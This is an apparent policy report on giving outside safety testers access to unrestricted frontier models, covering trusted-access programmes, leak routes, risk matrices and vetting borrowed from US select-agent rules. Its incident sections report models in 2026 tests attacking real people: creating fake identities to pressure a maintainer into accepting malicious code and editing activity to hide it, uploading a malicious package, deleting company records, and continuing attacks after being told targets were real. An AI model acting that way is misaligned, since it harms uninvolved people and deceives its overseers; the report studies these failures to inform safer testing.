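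An individual must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new approval for current models.

Some activities stay off limits at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks during permitted work. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so the ordinary biology safeguards still apply to users in the highest tier. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons an organisation might not be admitted, including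 a legal environment in which someone could compel it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

### Programmes for biologists

The life-science schemes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both medical and harmful applications. The models still block anything associated with making a weapon, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

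OpenAI asks applicants for its wider trusted access in biology to prove who they are, where they work and that they have authority to apply. Their research must also fit their institution's mission, so a software firm would presumably find it hard to justify work on viruses. OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, also uses trust-based access.

Anthropic at first blocked most professional biology work on Fable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, mainly to stop the safeguards from catching harmless questions. Virology and toxicology remained blocked. That month Anthropic still directed researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models, while it worked with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos, which the first participants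 had already joined. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2 through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Why these programmes do not serve testers

Programmes for approved professionals unblock what people need for legitimate work and keep the rest blocked, but safety testers need to see the rest too. For example, suppose a tester used OpenAI's special access programme to assess whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The tester would get more detailed answers until a request was recognisably about a weapon, and would then be blocked. They would learn little about what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards.

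The rule against stated malicious intent creates a similar difficulty in Anthropic's cyber programme. A defender can truthfully say that a request is part of an authorised test of the company's own network, but a safety tester often has to write as a criminal would, partly to learn whether the model helps and partly because the wording affects what it does. The programme also offers nothing extra for tests of biological skill, and its entry categories cover people who use Claude to test computer systems, not organisations that want to test Claude itself.

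Another problem is that these schemes mostly supply models the company has already launched, which is too late to inform the release. Data terms also differ. Anthropic keeps the data of most cyber programme members so that it can look for misuse, which is reasonable for commercial customers. But a tester may have good reason to keep questions private, since a developer that has seen them could train later models on them, even by accident. OpenAI is willing to waive retention for some testers, which suggests that companies can treat the two groups differently.

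Cybersecurity is the partial exception, because a tester could learn a great deal from GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95% of requests for advanced security work in OpenAI's tests. But if its few refusals are mostly for the most destructive requests, a safety tester couldn't measure the abilities of most concern. Testers could find out by running the same tasks on a helpful-only version. If the scores matched, later testers could reasonably use GPT-5.6-Cyber instead.

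Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives the companies a say in which defenders have the strongest tools. This affects competition among security firms, but in safety testing it also affects the evidence, because a company that picks its testers can leave out the ones most likely to find fault. A professional programme could admit every deserving hospital and bank without fixing that problem.

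In 2026, Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for a further expansion of Project Glasswing, alongside infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software. This would help testers get access to Mythos, but if they received it on the same terms as other members, they would still not have a helpful-only model.

### What outsiders lack, and why companies keep the group small

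Most researchers have none of the access AISI asked companies for in 2024. Without an agreement, they can usually test a closed model only through the public product, with its filters and refusals in place.

Testers with agreements can still lack important material. OpenAI reports that AISI often did not receive summaries of Astra's reasoning through the ordinary user interface. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI had planned to use the summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, so the gap affected the safety of the testing as well as its results.

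Scientists outside the approved institutions complain instead that safeguards get in the way of ordinary research. OpenAI concedes that its standard protections "can create high friction" for some of them. Admitting more scientists to the life-science programmes would address this complaint, but it would do much less for a safety researcher who needs to see how a model responds to a request for a weapon.

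The companies keep the group small mainly because the models are dangerous. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. It judged the model to be below its threshold for new kinds of weapon, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. When it explained the limits on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. These dangers are a good reason not to sell such a model to the general public, but a weaker reason not to lend one to a few testers, who could work under controls that would be impractical for thousands of customers.

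SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic considers direct, unrestricted use of a model the riskiest kind, and thinks the risk falls sharply when people receive only a defensive product such as a software patch. That safer form of access is of little use for testing, because testers have to ask the dangerous question and read the whole answer to judge what an attacker could get.

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can yet carry out assessments that are both rigorous and secure. Its report describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve outsiders based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The shortage is probably real, but the companies' caution helps to maintain it, because an organisation can hardly build a record of handling helpful-only models safely if nobody gives it access to one. The Forum also says that the field has no technical standards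 for these assessments. A rejected new tester may therefore have no agreed list of what to improve before applying again, whereas a penetration-testing firm can read Anthropic's requirements and get the required accreditation.

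## How access can lead to harm

A tester could misuse a model that does not refuse, and so could anyone who obtains the tester's login, a file of the model's answers or a copy of the model. The model can also do damage without a human attacker. In the most serious testing incidents made public in 2026, models with reduced safeguards went outside the exercise and attacked the systems of people who were not involved.

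### Five routes to harm

| Route | What an attacker gains | How long it lasts | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester misuses the model | Answers to any request, with a legitimate reason to ask | Until the developer ends the access | The developer can revoke the key but can't take back the answers |
| Someone steals or borrows a tester's credentials | The same answers, without passing any checks | Until someone notices | As above, and the developer may never learn who the user was |
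| Dangerous outputs leak | Finished answers, but no chance to ask follow-up questions | As long as the answers stay useful | Rarely, once people have made copies |
| Someone steals the weights | The whole model, free of monitoring and limits | Until equally good models are freely available | No |
| The model acts outside the test | Usually nothing, since the harm falls on strangers | Until someone stops the run, or longer if the model leaves code or accounts behind | Partly |

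Deliberate misuse is hard to detect because a tester's job is to ask for dangerous things. A request for help with a pathogen looks the same in the developer's logs whether the tester plans to report the answer or use it. A tester could also collect answers in bulk and use them to train another model, a process called distillation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. A copy distilled from a model without refusal training would probably answer harmful requests too. Making a good copy takes a large number of answers, so the danger is greater over months of unlimited access than in a one-week test.

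Someone who steals one credential may use it to find others. In 2025, thieves stole login tokens for Salesloft's AI chatbot, which other businesses had connected to their Salesforce accounts. According to Hurel and colleagues, the thieves copied large volumes of customer data and were looking mainly for more credentials. Revoking the first token would not have stopped them from using any other credentials they had found. A tester's account can also stay active after a test ends, which gives a thief more time to find it.

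The harm from a leaked answer depends on its subject. Code that exploits a flaw in a program loses most of its value once users install a patch, whereas a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could stay useful for decades. Information can also leak without being stolen. One of Anthropic's contractors left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone, though there is no evidence that anyone misused the contents.

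Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies, much as with a stolen pathogen culture. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Testers who work over an interface never hold the weights, so giving them access to a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, adds little risk of this kind of theft. Stealing the helpful-only version would also give a thief little advantage over stealing the ordinary one, because the thief could train the refusals out of the ordinary version.

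### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-known case of access reaching the wrong people came in April 2026 and involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used earlier leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was.

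Anthropic's own statement was narrower. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* quotes the company as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or beyond that environment, according to The Next Web.

The evidence that the group had access is fairly strong, because its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. What they did with it is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks, but its account relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had viewed. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the public doesn't know when the access ended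 or whether anyone else got in the same way.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached the model, but gave no evidence.

The contractor was not a safety tester, and nothing suggests that the group had a helpful-only version. The case is still relevant to safety testing because testers also work for outside organisations, in environments the developer may not control. The distinction between misuse and stolen credentials is also unclear here, since someone with legitimate access appears to have helped people without it, and stronger passwords do little to prevent an approved user from sharing access.

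### The UK tests of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

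In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files to try to get them to run malicious code.

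Runs that AISI had treated as separate could affect one another through the public internet. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left behind accounts that later agents found and reused. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in the open. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the internet, but the set-up did not work and there was no sign that anyone connected to the server.

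The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

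AISI named several causes: the models pursued the goal persistently, the task was hard, and faulty instructions made it harder in some runs. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these instructions prohibited the intended route, leaving little or no way to succeed within the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because a model also went out of bounds in some runs with the right instructions.

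The other causes were choices about the set-up. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation, which helps explain why the activity lasted three days. It had not told the models what internet use was allowed or that they must not manipulate people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. It had also accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

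Afterwards, AISI looked for similar cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages.

### What the October investigations added

The August report left open whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the model in a simulated version of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. According to Constantin, it kept attacking even after being told that the targets were real.

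These results make it hard to blame the incident on simple confusion. If the model had only been mistaken about its surroundings, correcting the mistake should have stopped the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies. They advise testers to count it as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

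Anthropic also treated the episode as a serious alignment failure, and found that its newer models began the same attack much less often in replays. But in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Mythos 5's refusal training was in place throughout and did not prevent the attacks. It is unclear whether a helpful-only version would behave worse. Training a model to answer every request could make it more willing to take harmful steps on its own, or it could change only how the model responds to requests. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

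### The misconfigured tests

Unlike AISI, the security company Irregular had not meant to give models internet access. It asked models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. In one test, the invented name of the target happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model attacked the real website through a basic security flaw, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. When OpenAI published its account in August, the investigation had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

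Anthropic reported related incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. All took place in evaluations that one partner had built, and Forkast identifies the partner as Irregular. Some of them had more serious effects than AISI's:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
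- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. Clues that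 it lacked permission made it much less likely to proceed.

Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents as tests. In a replica with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about these figures because, before acting, the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

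Removing safeguards contributed directly to these incidents. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. It also thinks none of the four would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The tests ran without either protection, though one would probably have been enough. A tester who needs the classifiers off therefore has more reason to make sure the network is closed. Both AISI and Anthropic have since tightened their controls.

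The compromise of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, arose in OpenAI's internal testing, so it is not a case of outside access.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

RUSI's matrix is meant to identify such risks before a test begins. Hurel and colleagues developed it from three workshops and discussions with 39 experts, with support from Google. Each row is a kind of access, such as sending queries or changing the weights, and each column is a risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access gives real help but isn't the main means, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements and don't estimate how often an attack will happen.

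The table below applies RUSI's ratings for queries to a test of a helpful-only model over an interface. The last column extends the matrix, which has no separate row for models that do not refuse.

| Risk | RUSI's rating for queries | Effect of removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the safeguards | High | The tester has none to get past |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Arguably high, because the model will answer directly |
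| Copying the model through its answers | Medium | No easier, but the copy would probably not refuse either |
| Theft or leak of credentials | Medium | No more likely, but worse if it happens |
| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Also worse if it happens |
| Working out how the developer built the model | Low | Little change |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Higher, because the records contain dangerous answers |

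RUSI considers queries one of the least risky kinds of access overall. This is partly because several of the risks it rates involve theft of the company's technology, whereas the main danger of a helpful-only model comes from its answers.

A developer would also need to consult more than one row of the matrix. A tester who stores transcripts holds evaluation data, for which RUSI rates accidental exposure as high. Another row covers models that can use tools and connect to other systems. There, RUSI rates access that persists after the test as high, because an attacker could hide a way back in through one of the tools.

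The matrix deliberately focuses on people and leaves out harm that begins with the model's own behaviour. RUSI published it in May, two months before the UK incident. Anyone using it now for a test in which the model can act should add a column for the model acting outside the test's limits. That column would be nearly empty for a test limited to questions and answers, with no tools or network access.

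### How much the access adds

The danger also depends on **marginal risk**, the harm that access adds beyond what an attacker could do with tools already available. The obvious alternatives are open-weight models. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months, and their refusals are a weak barrier. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, and describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on an open model in 2023. Criminals also use public products. One used Anthropic's Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

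The risk added by a leaked key can depend heavily on the model's age. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of completing some attack with the best open-weight model, 6% with a helpful-only version of an older closed model, and 25% with a helpful-only version of a newer one. A leak of the older model's key adds one percentage point to the attacker's chances, while a leak of the newer model's key adds 20. Once an open-weight model also gives the attacker a 25% chance, the newer model's key no longer adds anything, although an attacker may already have used it to cause harm.

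This is a good argument for sharing helpful-only versions of older or weaker models more freely. Testers could use them to develop methods, train staff and build a record of careful handling. Access to these models does not help much with the tests that inform a release, because those are tests of a new model.

Those who favour tight restrictions reply that a frontier model's lead is what makes it dangerous. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the second of its two cyber ranges. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* gives the model's success rate there as 3 in 10. On AISI's later and harder Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. An attacker with Astra could have done something that Sol never managed in those tests. Defenders have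 also had the least time to repair the flaws a new model can find during the few months when it leads. A biological weapon made in those months would be just as deadly even if others could make it later.

The reply is persuasive about the newest models, but it applies to everyone who can use them. The developer's staff have access to the same model, and thousands of people at approved companies may too. A few more testers add little to the number of people who could leak it, but they add more risk if their version has fewer safeguards than the one those companies use.

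The harm from a leaked helpful-only login also depends on the public version of the same model. If attackers can easily trick the public version into answering, the login mainly adds convenience, but if that version has strong safeguards, the login gives them something they could not otherwise get. Better safeguards on the public version therefore increase both the need for helpful-only testing and the harm a leak could do.

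### The record of deliberate misuse

There appears to be no publicly known case of a tester causing harm by deliberately misusing a model. This is mildly reassuring, but the record is short. Hurel and colleagues note that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Suppose nobody misused any of them. If the assessments were independent and the true rate of misuse were one in 20, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing none in 30 (0.95^30). It would take around 3,000 assessments without misuse to make a rate of one in 1,000 look unlikely, and even that rate could be too high if the misuse could lead to a biological weapon.

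The record may also be incomplete. There is no comprehensive system for reporting such incidents, and developers and testers have reasons to keep quiet about them. Some incidents go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the January attack by Opus 4.6, which was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That search looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, so it would not have detected a tester who wrote down a dangerous answer.

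## Vetting the people

A tester who keeps a dangerous answer may never be caught, so a developer has good reason to check people before giving them a model that does not refuse. Since 2003, the United States has run such checks on people who handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins it regulates. The checks are good at finding disqualifying records but poor at detecting bad intentions. The FBI held an army scientist with a security clearance responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters.

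### How a scientist gets approval

Each registered institution has a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance with the rules. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes how this official submits a scientist's name to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, which issues a personal identifying number. The scientist fills in an FBI form, the official signs it, and the institution mails it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. FBI analysts then search electronic records, a step called a security risk assessment, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture uses the result to grant or refuse access.

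The rule covers anyone who could get hold of an agent, including a cleaner with a key to the freezer. FindLaw reproduces the statute that lists the "restricted persons" whom the government must refuse. They are people who:

- face an indictment or have a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- are fugitives from justice
- use controlled drugs unlawfully
- are in the United States unlawfully
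- have a formal ruling of mental unfitness against them, or a past committal to a mental institution
- are nationals of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they have permanent residence in the United States
- act for the government of such a country
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- belong to or act for a terrorist organisation

A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent can go to prison for up to ten years. The government may also refuse access to anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent group or working for a foreign power. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, also allows refusal whenever it is necessary to protect public health and safety. Anyone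 refused has 180 days to appeal but stays barred in the meantime.

Approval lasts at most three years. Between renewals, the FBI gets an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records its analysts search, which include criminal, immigration and terrorism databases and the mental health records of veterans. The only foreign criminal records on the list are Canadian. The FBI could therefore miss a scientist's offence in France or India unless it had also reached an American database.

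At the end of 2024, the year covered by the Federal Select Agent Program's latest annual report, 8,902 people had approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, counting renewals and people approved at more than one institution. The FBI identified 18 people as restricted; four of them appealed, and all lost. The report does not give the number of applications, but these figures imply about four refusals per 1,000 decisions. The long-term rate is similar. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments in total and found 500 restricted persons, or about 0.6%.

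Of those 18, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one was refused on the mental health ground. The government refused nobody that year for suspected terrorism or for working for a foreign power. The low refusal rate is weak evidence of how well the screening works, because an institution is unlikely to nominate someone it expects to fail, and people with a record may never apply.

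### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

In 2012 the government created a stricter category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or severe economic damage. Tier 1 includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the anthrax bacterium. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) requires institutions to assess each person's suitability before giving them access to these agents. About half of the 230 registered institutions had approval to hold Tier 1 agents in 2024.

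The institution makes this assessment in addition to the FBI's. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends judging the "whole person", weighing good and bad information together. An institution might confirm degrees with the universities that awarded them, look at where the applicant has lived, and consider minor offences that the FBI's assessment ignores. It might also ask colleagues whether the applicant is honest, emotionally stable, or vulnerable to coercion. It may judge an applicant who admits to an old offence more favourably than one who tries to hide it.

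The assessment continues after the person starts work. Under the eCFR rules for Tier 1, every institution needs procedures for staff to report problems that affect their own suitability or a colleague's. The Federal Select Agent Program also suggests annual performance reviews and periodic checks of criminal records and visas. Someone who is ill or going through a difficult period can temporarily "opt out" of Tier 1 work. The program does not require the institution to report this, so people can admit to a problem without ending their careers.

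Institutions have a lot of freedom in how they vet people, so two careful institutions could reach different decisions about the same person. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on suitability explains that the regulations don't require drug tests or credit checks, and that there is no standard form for recording an assessment.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped to develop anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

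The scientific evidence was weaker than the government first suggested. Investigators had found several genetic variants in the spores from the letters and matched them to a flask of anthrax that Ivins kept. In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that it could not, on its own, establish where the spores came from. The match was consistent with the flask being the source, but the same variants could have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the spores did come from the flask, other people at the institute had access to it. The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

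The evidence that vetting failed is stronger and doesn't depend on whether Ivins sent the letters. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff studied his medical records and reported in 2011 that his long history of mental illness and disturbing behaviour should have disqualified him from a clearance. The people responsible for vetting him could have found much of this history if they had followed up. In 2000, Ivins described his paranoid thoughts in emails to a colleague.

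The FBI's security risk assessments did not exist in 2001, and they probably would not have stopped him even if they had. He kept working at the institute for years after they began, so he presumably passed one. He had no criminal conviction, and psychiatric treatment is a ground for refusal only if it involves a formal ruling or committal. The Tier 1 rules, which came after the FBI had named him, address this weakness more directly, because a colleague who received such an email today would be expected to report it.

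It is uncertain how much these extra checks help. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability programme because there was too little evidence that such programmes identify dangerous insiders. Someone with a grievance can give good answers in an interview, and many people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous. The practical lesson from Ivins is that an institution should follow up the warnings it already has and should not treat a clearance as proof that someone is safe.

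### How AI companies and governments check people

The trusted access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly check who applicants are and whether their work gives them a reason to use the model. The ID and background checks in Anthropic's cyber programme, for example, make it hard to apply under a false name but do much less to stop a real professional with bad intentions.

Neither company appears to publish how it vets the individuals who safety-test its models. A company may rely on the testing organisation to choose its own staff, much as an institution does for Tier 1. That can work if the organisation has a proper procedure, but the company needs to know what that procedure is.

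Government testers are usually vetted more thoroughly. AISI's staff are civil servants, so they have had at least the British government's baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. Jobs that involve more sensitive material require a higher clearance, which adds checks of security and financial records. The American pathogen rules suggest that a company should not rely on clearance alone. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, an institution may use a security clearance to complement its suitability assessment, but the clearance may not cover everything the institution needs to know. For example, a clearance might not reveal that a tester is careless with files.

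The most developed proposal for matching checks to danger comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter, January 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 experts to propose rules for specialised tools, such as models that predict how proteins behave. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the framework's four risk levels. The lowest includes programs that predict which proteins interact, and the highest includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with laboratory data on what those genomes do.

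The checks depend on the risk level and the kind of access. Some users face no checks, while others must provide documents describing their project and have oversight from their institution. Using a tool through a developer's interface is less risky than downloading it, because the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place.

A helpful-only version of a leading general-purpose model like Claude or GPT would probably belong in the top level of NTI's framework, although NTI did not write the framework for such models. The project check suits safety testing well because a tester can usually state which model they want, what they plan to ask it, who will see the answers and when the work will end. Hurel and colleagues also recommend need-to-know and time-bound access for outside testing. A project check would expose an applicant with no real reason to use the model, but it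 would not have exposed Ivins, who had a good reason to work with anthrax.

### How much screening can achieve

Suppose companies want to give 500 testers access to helpful-only models, and each tester has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inclined to misuse them. Without screening, the expected number of such testers is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. If screening catches half of them, the expected number falls to 0.25, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 22% (1 − 0.9995^500).

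The table shows how this changes with better screening or fewer testers. Each cell gives the expected number of people inclined to misuse the model, followed by the chance that there is at least one. The figures are hypothetical.

| Screening | 500 testers | 100 testers | 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 (39%) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.02 (2%) |
| Catches half | 0.25 (22%) | 0.05 (5%) | 0.01 (1%) |
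| Catches 90% | 0.05 (5%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.002 (0.2%) |

Cutting the group from 500 people to 100 reduces the risk as much as raising the catch rate from 50% to 90%. A company can easily limit the size of the group, but nobody knows how to raise the catch rate that much. This favours giving each model only to the people who need it for a particular test, even if many more have passed the checks.

The rate of one in 1,000 is a guess, and experience with pathogens suggests it may be too high. If it applied to the 8,902 people with approval, and screening had caught half of those inclined to misuse, four or five such people would have access to select agents now. Yet the Federal Select Agent Program reports no illness or death among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. Such people may be rarer than one in 1,000 or may seldom act, and other controls, such as locks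 and inventories, may also stop them. A dangerous answer from a model is easier to take away than a culture of anthrax, because a tester can remember it.

Even a 1% chance of misuse may be too high if the result could be a biological weapon, so screening alone can't justify access. The company also has to limit what each person can do with the model and make misuse easier to detect. Screening also doesn't protect against someone who steals an honest tester's login, or against a model that leaves the test environment by itself, as happened at AISI in July 2026.

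### Delay, privacy and the people left out

Stricter screening also turns away more honest people. If the checks in the example wrongly rejected 2% of honest applicants, they would exclude about ten people while reducing the expected number of misusers by 0.25, or 40 honest people for every misuser caught. An objective list of grounds reduces such mistakes and lets applicants see in advance whether they qualify. An early inspection by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the FBI's assessments with providing a clear standard for access. Judging someone's character doesn't provide a clear standard, although it might catch people the list misses.

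Delay is a serious problem when a tester has only a week with a model. A check that takes two weeks, which is Anthropic's target for the middle tier of its cyber programme, would take longer than the test. The obvious remedy is to vet a pool of testers before any model is ready. The select agent rules have two further features worth copying. A Responsible Official can ask for a faster assessment for good cause, such as a short visit by a prominent researcher. A person approved at one institution can also work at others without another assessment, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on security risk assessments. A tester who works with several AI companies would benefit from the same arrangement.

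The privacy problem is harder, because suitability checks can cover a tester's health, finances and friendships. A safety tester may also have to publish findings that embarrass the company, so letting that company hold a file on the tester's private life would be unwise. It would be better for the tester's employer or an independent body to make the checks and tell the company only whether the tester passed. The FBI plays a similar role, searching the records but leaving the decision to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture.

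The select agent rules exclude some people regardless of their character. An Iranian scientist without permanent residence in the United States, for example, can't get approval. Applicants must also be physically in the country, which makes sense for someone who will work in an American laboratory. For AI testing, the same rule would exclude AISI's staff in London, who can use a model over the internet. British clearance has a similar weakness, since the higher levels usually require several years' residence in the UK.

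Independent researchers have no institution to nominate them. An established testing organisation could take them on as guests and vouch for them. Another option is to have an approved person escort them, as some laboratories do. The Federal Select Agent Program lets an unapproved person enter an area with select agents if an approved escort stays with that person and can prevent access to the agents. In AI testing, an unapproved expert in virology could write the questions while an approved tester put them to the model. The expert could then see the scores and a summary with the dangerous details removed. This would be slower and would lose some of the expert's judgement, but it would bring in knowledge that the approved group might lack.

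### When no criminal-record check is available

Some countries do not provide reliable criminal records, or will not share them with a foreign company. Even when a certificate is available, it may mean little if the government prosecutes its critics or protects its friends. In the United States, convictions and indictments accounted for only seven of the 18 refusals in 2024, which suggests that losing this check matters less than it might seem. A company could combine other evidence instead, much of it already part of the Tier 1 guidance.

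| What to establish | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport check in person or by live video | Proves a name and nothing about conduct |
| Career | Confirmation direct from universities, employers and licensing bodies | Leaves gaps between jobs |
| Conduct | Interviews with past supervisors and colleagues, including some the applicant did not suggest | Friends and rivals may both mislead |
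| Serious offences | Signed declaration, court and news records, and police certificates from other countries where the person has lived | Depends partly on honesty |
| Links to hostile groups | Sanctions lists, and help from a trusted government where possible | A company can't see intelligence records itself |

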